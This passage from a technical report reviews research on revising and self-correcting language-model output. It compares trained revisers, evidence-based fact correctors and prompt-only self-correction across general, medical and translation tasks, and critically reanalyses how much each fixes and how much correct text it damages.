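Rewriting can fail even when detection works on new data, because the reviser may lack the information needed to fix an error or may introduce mistakes into the correct text around it.

### Learning from corrected answers

The best-known trained reviser is a few years old. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, collected about 27,000 questions and had open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, and kept any answer that already met the standard. Each training example holds a question x, an original answer yₒ and a corrected answer y꜀. Training minimises

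L(φ) = −E[log μ(y꜀ | yₒ, x)]

where μ is the probability that the reviser, with weights φ, gives to the corrected answer after reading the question and the original, and E is the average over the examples. This is ordinary supervised training with a draft added to the input. The team argues that improving a draft is easier than answering from scratch, so a small model is enough. They also began with a warm-up, in which the "correction" was simply a copy of the original answer. This taught the reviser to leave text alone by default, and it improved the final results.

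The finished reviser takes a question and any model's answer, and writes a new answer without a separate detector. It doesn't need the other model's weights, so a company can use it with a model it rents.

Ji and colleagues attached revisers of three sizes to 11 models and tested them on five datasets, covering emotional conversations, dialogue summaries, two sets of unsafe questions, and TruthfulQA. The revisers also made answers to the unsafe questions from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 more helpful and more harmless, although none of these three models had written the original answers in the training data. This is fairly good evidence that a trained reviser can work on text from a model whose answers it was not trained on.

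The evidence that Aligner corrects factual errors is much weaker. The headline 68.9% average gain in helpfulness for the 7-billion-parameter reviser comes from the conversations and dialogue summaries. Helpfulness rose by 21.9% on the unsafe questions and by only 4.0% on TruthfulQA. All three revisers lowered GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA by 0.2% to 1.2%, while they raised the score of Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, by 10% to 17%. The losses for GPT-4 may be noise, but a small reviser without any documents probably could not correct many of GPT-4's factual errors. Aligner mostly learned a better manner of answering, which is a different skill from getting facts such as drug doses right.

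Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, changed the unit of correction from the answer to the sentence. The main model writes one sentence, the reviser copies or rewrites it, and the main model continues from the revised version. The training loss becomes

L(θ) = −E[log A(y² | y¹, q + p)]

where A is the reviser's probability, θ its weights, q the question, p the revised answer so far, y¹ the new sentence and y² its correction. Fixing a sentence early can stop the main model from building on a mistake. The main model also does most of the work, so the reviser can be smaller.

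Stream Aligner's 2-billion-parameter reviser made Llama2-70B-Chat's answers up to 41.2% more helpful and 36.0% more harmless, although helpfulness began to fall after many rounds of revision because the answers grew too long. An 8-billion-parameter reviser improved Llama3-70B-Instruct's mathematics by 3.5%, but its training and test problems came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show that it would transfer to other datasets. Stream Aligner isn't strictly post-hoc, because it revises the answer before the main model has finished it, and it works only if that model can continue from an edited draft.

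### Looking up evidence before rewriting

Evidence-based revisers should depend less on what a small model has learned. In *CRITIC* (2023), a model writes an answer, criticises it using outside tools such as a search engine, and rewrites it. The loop ends when the model judges the answer correct or after a fixed number of rounds. CRITIC relies on examples in the prompt and needs no training for each task.

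*RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) splits the answer into atomic claims and searches once for documents on the original question. A language model labels each claim true, false or not mentioned in the documents. RAC then corrects the false claims, keeps the rest, and rewrites the answer to match the resulting list. Li and Flanigan also tried removing the claims that the documents didn't mention, but this gave worse results in early experiments.

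RAC checks claims before correcting them only when the original model used retrieved documents. Without retrieved documents, it sends every claim to the correction step because so many need fixing. With retrieved documents, most claims are right, and Li and Flanigan found that correcting everything added more errors than it removed. Their tests of two older correctors show the same effect. The table gives FActScore, roughly the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports, for biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

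| Corrector | Biographies written from memory | Biographies written with retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 93.4 |
| RARR | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| CRITIC | 85.2 | 92.0 |

The two columns use the same task, model and correctors, and differ only in the quality of the starting text. That difference turns a gain into a loss for both correctors, as expected from the break-even rate. Li and Flanigan ran these competing correctors themselves, so the original developers might have got better scores, but the change from gain to loss is hard to explain by poor tuning alone.

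### FactCorrector's algorithm

FactCorrector, from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, builds on this approach but weighs all the evidence together. It works as follows.

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims and replaces pronouns and partial names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. The corrector searches Google for each claim and keeps the top three results, including up to 4,000 characters from each linked page.
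3. A language model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages support or contradict one another.
4. A graphical model, which is a network of linked probabilities, combines these estimates. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5 of being true, and a passage from a reliable source starts at 0.99. The corrector labels a claim true if its final probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5.
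5. The reviser receives the answer, the false and unverified claims, and the passages linked to the false ones. It corrects the false claims and removes the unverified ones.
6. The corrector measures the precision of the new version. It keeps the version if precision has risen and otherwise stops with the old one. It repeats the whole process until precision reaches a chosen threshold or stops rising.

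Precision here is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, and the rule for accepting a revision y′ of an answer y is

Pr(y′) > Pr(y)

The rule ignores what the reviser removed. Suppose an answer makes eight claims, six of them supported, so its precision is 0.75. A revision with only four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and passes, even though it has lost at least two true claims. A revision that keeps both errors and adds eight true background claims also passes, with 14 of 16 supported, or 0.875. The second case is plausible because corrected answers often contained more claims than the originals. With Mixtral as the language model, the average in one dataset rose from 8 claims to 15.

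Step 5 also matters when the domain changes. RAC keeps claims that its documents don't mention, whereas FactCorrector removes them. If a hospital's library covers a rare disease poorly, RAC will leave errors in place and FactCorrector will delete correct advice.

### Results on three datasets

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector with four language models. In each test, they used the same model in both the corrector and FactReasoner, the automatic assessor that measured precision. The table shows precision before and after correction.

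| Language model | VELI5 | Biographies | AskHistorians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% → 97% | 65% → 91% | 89% → 92% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 70% → 93% | 64% → 87% | 84% → 87% |
| Granite-4.0-small | 74% → 93% | 72% → 90% | 89% → 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% → 84% | 56% → 75% | 69% → 67% |

The team built the VELI5 dataset from Reddit questions asking for simple explanations. Half of its answers are popular replies by people, and the other half are false answers that Mixtral wrote on request. Some of the false answers are absurd, such as one explaining that the creator of Bitcoin stayed anonymous by using his real name and giving interviews. FactCorrector raised precision by about 21 points on average, but asking the language model to rewrite the answer from memory raised it by 17. FactCorrector's gain therefore partly reflects errors that a model can fix without evidence.

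On the biographies, which are ChatGPT's accounts of people with Wikipedia pages, FactCorrector again gained about 21 points. A much simpler method, which rewrites the answer using passages found for the question alone, gained 20, so FactCorrector's network of claims and passages seems to add little here.

AskHistorians contains 200 questions from a history forum, with answers by Llama-3.3-70B. Two of the four assessors rated these answers 89% precise before revision, which left little to correct. The next table gives the mean relative gain in precision, calculated for each answer as 2 × (after − before) / (after + before), so 0.03 is an improvement of about 3%.

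| Corrector on AskHistorians | Mixtral | Llama | Granite | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | +0.02 | +0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RAC | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.12 |
| CRITIC | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Rewriting from memory | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.49 |
| Rewriting from passages on the question | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

The correctors other than FactCorrector had negative gains in 12 of 16 cases, though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write in their summary that all of these correctors had negative gains. RAC improved the answers with Llama and gpt-oss, and its average gain over the four models was +0.02, about the same as FactCorrector's. The safer conclusion is that FactCorrector did little harm to good answers and CRITIC did a fair amount.

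FactCorrector's results need some caution because those for Granite and gpt-oss are identical in every column of the detailed table, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. In the before-and-after figures, precision for gpt-oss falls from 69% to 67%. This shouldn't happen if the corrector keeps only improvements, unless the assessor scores the same text differently on different runs or the team didn't apply that rule.

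The four assessors also gave the same original AskHistorians answers different scores, ranging from 69% to 89%. That difference is larger than the gain from any corrector on this dataset. The team describes its significance tests as strong evidence that FactCorrector beats every rival, but only 25 of the 48 comparisons have a p-value below 0.05, including 4 of the 12 against RAC.

### When every claim is already right

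Testing a corrector on correct text directly measures the damage it does. The CONFLICTS dataset has 100 claims from Wikidata, which the team treats as true. The corrector received each claim with one supporting and one contradicting passage, and the best outcome was to leave the claim unchanged. DeepSeek-3.2 then judged whether the output kept the original meaning.

| Claims that kept their meaning | Mixtral | Llama | Granite small | Granite tiny | gpt-oss |
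|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | 87% | 60% | 78% | 97% | 66% |
| RAC | 87% | 77% | 73% | 84% | 89% |
| CRITIC | 41% | 31% | 20% | 77% | 9% |

FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 60% to 97% of true claims, depending on the language model, and RAC preserved slightly more on average. The two simpler rewriting methods preserved only 6% to 40%, but they had little chance of doing well on this test because their prompts prohibited copying the original answer.

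Every claim in this test comes with a false passage, which makes the test harsher than ordinary use. But similar conditions could arise in medicine or law, where an old drug label might appear beside a new one, or an overruled case beside the current one.

### What people found in the corrected answers

Human annotators also checked FactCorrector's revisions of 30 VELI5 answers, which originally contained an average of 2.30 wrong claims and 4.40 correct ones. They judged that it had properly corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims, but had failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct claims and had only partly preserved a further 9.2%.

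On average, the reviser fixed about 1.55 wrong claims per answer (2.30 × 0.674) and lost about 1.22 correct ones (4.40 × 0.277). The net gain was only about a third of a claim per answer, although precision rose by around 20 points.

The study doesn't separate claims the reviser dropped from claims it made false, so a lost claim may be either. How much an omission matters depends on the use. Leaving out a detail about a battle may not matter to someone reading about history, but a patient could need a warning about contrast dye that the reviser removed.

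If losing a correct claim counts as much as fixing a wrong one, correction breaks even when 0.277 / (0.674 + 0.277), or about 29%, of the claims are wrong. In these answers, 34% were wrong, so correction was only just worthwhile. If a lost claim counts half as much as a fixed one, the break-even rate falls to 17%. In answers that are 89% correct, like those in AskHistorians, a reviser with the same rates would fix about 7 claims in every 100 and lose about 25. Precision wouldn't show this loss if the reviser had merely dropped the claims.

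Thirty answers is a small sample, and results varied widely between them. The labels "wrong" and "correct" also seem to have come from the automatic assessor, which makes mistakes. Still, this is the only part of the evaluation in which people compared the corrected text claim by claim with the original, so it deserves more weight than the automatic scores.

### Does FactCorrector adapt across domains?

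Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say in their abstract that their method "adapts across domains without retraining", and their experiments do run one method on several datasets without retraining it. But those datasets contain Reddit explanations, biographies, history answers and Wikidata facts, all general knowledge that a Google search can usually settle. None contains questions from medical, legal or financial practice, so the experiments don't show whether the corrector can find the right version of a rule and apply its exceptions, as a securities lawyer would need it to.

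The scoring further weakens the claim. FactReasoner identifies the wrong claims for the reviser, then scores the revised answer using the same language model and search engine. If it misreads a source, the reviser will write the error into the answer and FactReasoner will score it as correct. This could happen more often in professional fields, where the wording of sources is harder to interpret. The obvious remedy is an independent check by professionals, such as the cardiology audit later in this report.

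The team also trained a version that needs only one call to a language model for each correction. It learned from about 14,000 examples in VELI5, with FactCorrector's output as the target answers. Averaged over the four assessors, its relative gain in precision was 0.19 on VELI5, 0.02 on the biographies and −0.10 on AskHistorians. The full FactCorrector gained 0.39 on the biographies. On the two datasets it was not trained on, the trained version's precision rose in three cases out of eight and fell in four. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues still say it generalises reasonably well, because most of its gains are not negative. A reviser that looks up evidence seems to generalise to new data much better than one trained on a single dataset, at least when the search engine covers both datasets.

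### Removing an error without correcting it

A reviser can also look successful when it removes an error without supplying the right answer. In *HalluClean*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) measured error removal and correct replacement separately. Their corrector uses only prompts and no outside evidence. The language model plans how to check a text, carries out the plan, decides whether the text contains a hallucination, and if so rewrites it using its own analysis.

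The table shows results with GPT-3.5 on five tasks. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the error was gone. For most tasks, a correction counted as acceptable if its similarity to a reference answer exceeded a fixed threshold.

| Task | Errors removed | Acceptable corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 72.5% | 25.5% |
| Dialogue | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| Summaries | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| Unanswerable mathematics problems | 75.5% | 45.0% |
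| Self-contradictions | 87.3% | 79.3% |

In question answering, almost two thirds of the apparent successes fail the stricter measure, probably because the prompt often doesn't contain the answer to a factual question, whereas a summary comes with the document it should match. A reviser without evidence can turn "do not take metformin below an eGFR of 45" into "ask your doctor whether your kidneys are healthy enough", which removes the error but doesn't answer the question. Some of the gap may come from good answers worded differently from the reference, though this affects the other tasks too.

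Zhao and Zhang base their claim that HalluClean is robust in medicine and finance only on its detection results, which were F1 scores of 91.7% and 81.7% on two medical datasets and 73.4% on a financial one. These scores don't show that it can correctly rewrite a medical or financial answer.

### Rejecting harmful revisions in a medical task

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to professional work, with a test on 962 questions about real hospital discharge summaries. A model answers the question and then looks for the most serious error in its answer. If it finds one, it writes a new answer with the help of an example from a similar case. It then checks the new answer, and the system keeps the original if the new one seems to contain more errors.

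| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 85.9% | <0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% | 94.1% | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 92.8% | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 98.0% | 0.07 |

No model got worse, even those that began above 90%, and the gains for three of the five were statistically significant. On AskHistorians, by contrast, there were losses. The rule for rejecting revisions may partly explain the better results here, but the seven strategies the team compared do not include the same system without that rule. The discharge summary also stays in the prompt, so the model can use the evidence again.

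BioMistral gained little, even though it is the only model with specialised medical training. It often didn't follow the instruction to find its own mistakes, and long discharge notes took up most of its limited input length.

These gains are probably somewhat optimistic. The table reports the best result for each model, and the accuracies are adjusted for mistakes by GPT-4o, which marked the answers. The adjustment multiplies every difference by 1.25 and relies on an error rate the team estimated from only 13 wrong answers. The model also judges its own revision, and models tend to accept their own mistakes, so an outside check would be safer, particularly where a wrong change could hurt someone.

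### Why a reviser can work on news and fail on literature

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in machine translation. In automatic post-editing, a model learns from machine translations and professional translators' corrections of them, much as Aligner learns from questions and corrected answers. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this for English-to-Sinhala translation. They measured the share of words that would have to change to match the human version, so lower scores are better.

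Post-editing didn't harm news or Wikipedia articles, but it worsened literature and texts on mathematics and health. With a small Gemma model, the score for literature went from 24.98 to 25.85.

The initial error rate can't explain this pattern. The news translations started out best, at 7.93, and should have been the easiest to damage. English–Marathi translations started at about the same quality as the Sinhala literature, and post-editing improved them from 22.93 to 22.24. The type of text doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because post-editing made English–Tamil news worse, from 20.57 to 21.77.

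Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the training corrections were inconsistent. Translators had fixed real errors but also changed style as they pleased, so similar sentences were edited differently. About half of the edits to literature were purely stylistic. That proportion can't fully explain the problem, because it was almost the same for Wikipedia, and removing the stylistic edits from the training data didn't help. The team thinks the remaining edits also conflicted with one another. The evidence is indirect, but this explanation fits the results better than text type or translation quality does.

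If they are right, a law firm that wants to train a reviser on its partners' edits should first check whether the partners agree. Two lawyers may correct the same clause differently because their tastes differ, and a model can't learn a rule from such edits.

The reviser's confidence is also not a reliable way to tell good edits from bad ones. In the literary texts, the model gave its useful edits an average probability of 0.81 and its unnecessary edits 0.80, and the unnecessary edits were more than four times as common.

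The team proposes a quick test of whether a trained reviser has learned anything useful. It multiplies the probability of each word that doesn't appear nearby in the original by exp(−λ) and then rescales the probabilities. At λ = 0 the reviser edits freely, and at a high λ it copies the original. If some value in between gives better text than copying, at least some of the edits are worth having. For a set of poor Sinhala translations, the score (lower is better) was 59.19 with no editing, 56.89 with free editing and 55.21 at λ = 2, so limiting the edits improved the result. For literature, the small Gemma model did not beat copying at any setting. The test needs the reviser's word probabilities and a set of reference corrections, and the team has tried it only on translation.

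## Asking a model to correct itself: how results depend on the task

Self-correction is the easiest method to apply in a new domain because it requires neither the examples of good corrections that trained revisers need nor the documents that evidence-based revisers use. Whether it improves the output there depends heavily on the task.

### How the prompts work

Most experiments use one of two procedures, neither of which gives the model new evidence. In the two-step procedure, the model answers a question, then rereads the question and its answer before giving a final answer, which may be the same. In the three-step procedure, the model answers, writes a critique listing any mistakes it finds, then rereads the critique and answers again.

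The wording of the request affects how accurate the revised answers are. Zhang had 11 models reconsider the same first answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, under five different instructions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. Pushing models to switch answers increased the number of right answers they made wrong by more than the number of wrong answers they corrected.

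A rule that favours the first answer can eliminate the effect. In another of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 arithmetic problems right both before and after revision, and revision did no harm but also corrected no errors. In nearly every case the model either chose to keep its answer or gave no clear verdict, in which case the software kept the answer by default.

### Why the early successes did not hold up

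In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the three-step procedure and found that GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

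Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests, but their software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once they matched, so a right answer could never be lost. When Huang and colleagues applied this rule, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a model that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would fix half its errors in two rounds and reach about 88%, almost as high.

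Other gains came from poor first prompts. One published method raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task that requires a model to use a given list of words. Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt and got 81.8% without correction. Adding the correction step lowered the score to 75.1%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this literature and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks. Models could revise well when given reliable feedback, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

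### Logic puzzles and expert questions

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested that exception directly, with five models and six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are word games: Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. The others are:

- SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds.
- BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some multiple-choice and some open-ended.
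- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from which the team took expert-level multiple-choice questions.

SAT answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a formula might have three clauses: "A or not B", "B or C", and "not A or not C". Reading them shows that setting all three variables to true breaks the last clause. Changing C to false repairs it without breaking the others. With many variables and clauses, finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one still takes a single pass through the clauses.

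Self-correction significantly improved all five models on SAT. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65%, and Gemini Pro from 97% to 100%. On HLE, all five models improved by between 1 and 7 percentage points, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, three models improved and two got slightly worse.

Because the net changes leave out much of what happened, the next table gives the four possible outcomes for Claude Haiku 4.5 as shares of all questions, followed by two rates calculated from them.

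| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | BBEH, open | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 17.9% | 9.9% | 12.75% | 11.0% |
| Right to wrong | 0.0% | 6.8% | 13.25% | 8.5% |
| Stayed right | 75.6% | 22.0% | 21.75% | 2.5% |
| Stayed wrong | 6.4% | 61.3% | 52.25% | 78.0% |
| Share of right answers lost | 0% | 24% | 38% | 77% |
| Share of wrong answers repaired | 74% | 14% | 20% | 12% |

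On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, the model first answered 140 of 400 questions (35%) correctly. When asked to correct itself, it changed 53 of those right answers (about 38%) to wrong ones and corrected 51 of the 260 wrong ones. The 13.25-point loss and 12.75-point gain nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only half a point even though 104 answers switched between right and wrong.

The same conversion for all five models shows how much the losses depend on the task.

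| Share of right answers lost | SAT | BBEH, open | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 24% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 7% | 8% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 25% | 23% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | under 1% | 3% | 27% |

On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 22 of 200 questions right and lost 17 of them (77%), yet its accuracy rose because it corrected 22 others. A model that scores 11% on multiple-choice questions is probably guessing much of the time, and a second guess will usually be wrong even when the first was right. The 77% therefore reflects unstable answers as much as lost knowledge. "Gemini Pro" refers to two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE, so part of its jump from 3% to 27% may come from the change of model.

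The prompts also differed, with SAT using the two-step procedure and BBEH and HLE using the three-step one. Stav and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their main conclusions because they compare scores before and after correction within each benchmark. That reasoning supports the gain measured on each benchmark, but not a comparison between SAT and HLE. The second SAT prompt also told the model to check the clauses one by one, which the first prompt did not. A better first prompt might therefore have produced some of the SAT gain on its own, as it did in the word-list task.

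In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words. When asked to correct itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning. A high rate does not always mean a lower score, though, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved significantly.

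### How well checkability predicts the gain

Stav and colleagues looked for a pattern across the 23 kinds of task in the BBEH benchmark. They had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, score each task on how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs, then compared these scores with the average gain from self-correction. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Gains tended to be larger on tasks whose answers are easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that need more reasoning (0.54).

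Zebra puzzles, which require working out who owns what from a list of clues, gained 16.2 points. Film recommendations, which scored low on both measures, lost 4.3. But the task that scored highest for ease of checking, completing sequences of brackets, gained only 3.1 points, and a geometry task that needed a lot of reasoning lost 2.1. Initial accuracy was almost unrelated to the gain (0.05), so the pattern doesn't simply reflect how much room each task left for improvement.

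The prediction is less reliable for someone who uses only one model. The correlation with ease of checking ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaging over models tends to strengthen such correlations. The scores also come from language models rather than from people who do the tasks. They are a reasonable guide to where self-correction is worth trying, but not to how much it will help.

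Self-correction may not help even when answers are easy to check. BoolQ questions normally come with the passage needed to answer them, yet in Zhang's study revision lowered accuracy on BoolQ for 20 of 28 models, compared with 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. One possible reason is that a short reading question leaves little reasoning to redo, so revision mostly adds doubt.

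### One method from different starting points

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on seven datasets of everyday reasoning, mathematics and code. The methods' largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer, added 22 points on average on GPQA but only 1 on CommonSenseQA.

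The GPQA gain is hard to interpret because average accuracy before correction was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's usual four-option questions. Part of the gain may come from a weak first prompt or from answers that the scoring software couldn't read.

Tie and colleagues also measured repairs and losses separately for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes questions that test its own answer and then answers them. Overall, the model corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. The last row of the table shows the net change for each dataset, calculated from their figures with the net-change formula.

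| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPQA (science) | AQUA (mathematics) | HotpotQA (linked facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 32.3% | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 31.6% | 36.0% | 52.1% |
| Right answers spoiled | 8.1% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Estimated net change | +18.8 points | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |

The method had its best repair rate and lowest loss rate on HotpotQA, but it gained almost nothing there because the model had few errors to repair. These estimates are rough, since each dataset has only about 100 questions and the accuracies may come from slightly different samples. Models trained to reason at length, which usually start out more accurate, also gained little from extra correction.

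### Errors a model can fix but does not notice

A model may leave an error in place because it doesn't know better, or because it never reconsiders what it has written. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by planting identical errors in two places. In one condition, the user's message said that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same statement appeared at the start of the model's own answer, and the model continued from there. The measure is

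blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

so 0 means the model does equally well in both cases and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own text. Across 14 open models without special reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge but didn't use it. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

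*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, by Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), also found that models differ greatly in how well they correct themselves. They changed a number or operation in a model's half-finished solution and let it continue. The reasoning model R1 solved 89% of school arithmetic problems with the change and 96% without it. The three smallest models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, solved 9% to 12% with the change. When a model corrects its own mistakes while working, fewer remain for a later correction step to fix.

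As in tests of detectors, planted errors are probably easier to notice than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Pasting an answer into a new conversation as if someone else had written it is easy, but it probably won't reveal most mistakes. Tsui also never asks the model to review its answer in the main test, so the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often the two-step procedure fails.

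### Different results within medicine

Results can differ even between datasets from the same profession. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their answers up to ten times on MedQA, PubMedQA and HeadQA, which contains questions from Spanish specialist exams.

| Accuracy before → after | MedQA | HeadQA | PubMedQA |
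|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% → 88.8% | 91.4% → 90.6% | 70.8% → 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% → 76.0% | 79.1% → 79.1% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

These changes are small. The drop on HeadQA is two questions, and the largest gain on MedQA is about 15 questions out of 1,273. So the results are better evidence that self-correction brought no large benefit than that it helps on one exam and harms another. Extra rounds made little difference, partly because GPT-4o accepted its first answer more than 85% of the time.

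Hospitals may also encounter self-correction in products where several copies of a model discuss a case and revise text that other copies wrote. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared a single model with three such arrangements: a panel of specialists with a moderator, a debate, and a hierarchy in which later copies refine earlier answers. The study used four models and 200 cases from each of three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about patients' discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries.

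The team measured both the quality of the final answer and the share of hallucinated claims in each written explanation. Collaboration significantly lowered the hallucination rate in 4 of 36 comparisons and raised it in 8. All four reductions came from GPT-5.4-mini, and the eight increases came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B. About two of the 36 comparisons would look significant by chance, so single results are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain why the reductions all came from one model and the increases all came from the others.

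Better answers did not always come with better explanations. Collaboration improved the task score in 23 of the 36 comparisons. On the exam questions, DeepSeek's best arrangement raised accuracy from 87.5% to 89.5%, but the panel raised DeepSeek's share of claims that no reference could support or refute from 14.7% to 17.4%. A doctor who reads the explanation before acting on it could therefore be worse off with the more accurate system. The claim labels are noisy, however, since two human annotators agreed on only 64% of the factual claims they both checked.

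Changing the model that wrote the final answer often affected the results a lot, while using seven copies instead of three made little difference. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer for a group of Llama models, the share of contradicted claims on the exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini alone had 4.2%, so the rest of the group did not help on this measure.

In a separate experiment, Jang and colleagues showed each model its own errors, which a judge model with access to the reference material had flagged, and asked it to answer again. For exam claims that a reference contradicted, the prompt also included the contradicting passage. The experiment therefore tested self-correction with outside help. GPT-5.4-mini's contradicted claims fell from 4.2% to 2.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B showed no measurable improvement on any type of error.

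The four models ranked in the same order in both experiments, which fits the idea that collaboration works only when a model can revise well. Four models are too few to establish this, and DeepSeek is a partial exception. It used the feedback well but still produced more unsupported claims on exam questions when its copies collaborated, so it may be better at repairing errors than at finding them. A hospital that plans to add an outside detector should therefore test separately whether its model acts on correct feedback.

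### Predicting and measuring the effect in a new domain

As a first guess, self-correction is most likely to help when the model can check its answer using what is already in the prompt. A hospital might try it for checking that a discharge letter lists every drug in the patient's record, or that the separate doses add up to the stated daily total. It will probably help much less when the check depends on the model's memory, as with the eGFR limit for metformin.

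Including the source in the prompt doesn't guarantee that correction will work either. In Jang and colleagues' tests on discharge notes and summaries, collaboration barely changed how often explanations contradicted the source. The hospital therefore has to test correction on its own task, keeping the answers from before and after and counting how many stayed right, stayed wrong, became right or became wrong. It should divide the number that became wrong by the number that were right at the start, because a loss of 5 percentage points is about 6% of the right answers if 90% were right, but half of them if 10% were.

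The test should also include two simpler alternatives. One puts the checking instructions in the first prompt. The other uses the same number of model calls to generate independent answers and takes the most common one. On school arithmetic, Huang and colleagues got 88.2% accuracy from a vote over nine answers and 83.0% from a debate that also used nine answers.

If self-correction produces both large gains and large losses, revising only some answers may help. Zhang trained a classifier to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a second. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% with the classifier. Revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy on the cause-and-effect questions from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, and a hospital would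 need to tune and test such a classifier on its own cases.

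## Blocking unacceptable output: general guardrail models under professional rules

A guardrail model checks whether the chatbot is allowed to make a statement, whereas most of the correctors described so far check whether the statement is correct.

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Bloomberg study, gives examples of outputs that break a financial firm's rules. One recommends starting with a diversified portfolio of cheap index funds, and another states a named person's religion. Many advisers would agree with the first, and the second may well be correct, so a fact-checker could pass both. Conversely, an answer that gives the wrong founding year for a company is false but breaks no conduct rule.

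Whether the recommendation is a breach depends on who runs the chatbot. A fund manager whose business is advising clients takes little extra risk by giving advice, but a broker or software supplier that doesn't normally advise anyone may become an adviser by accident. No reference work can settle this, so the guardrail needs the firm's own policy.

### How a guardrail model learns its categories

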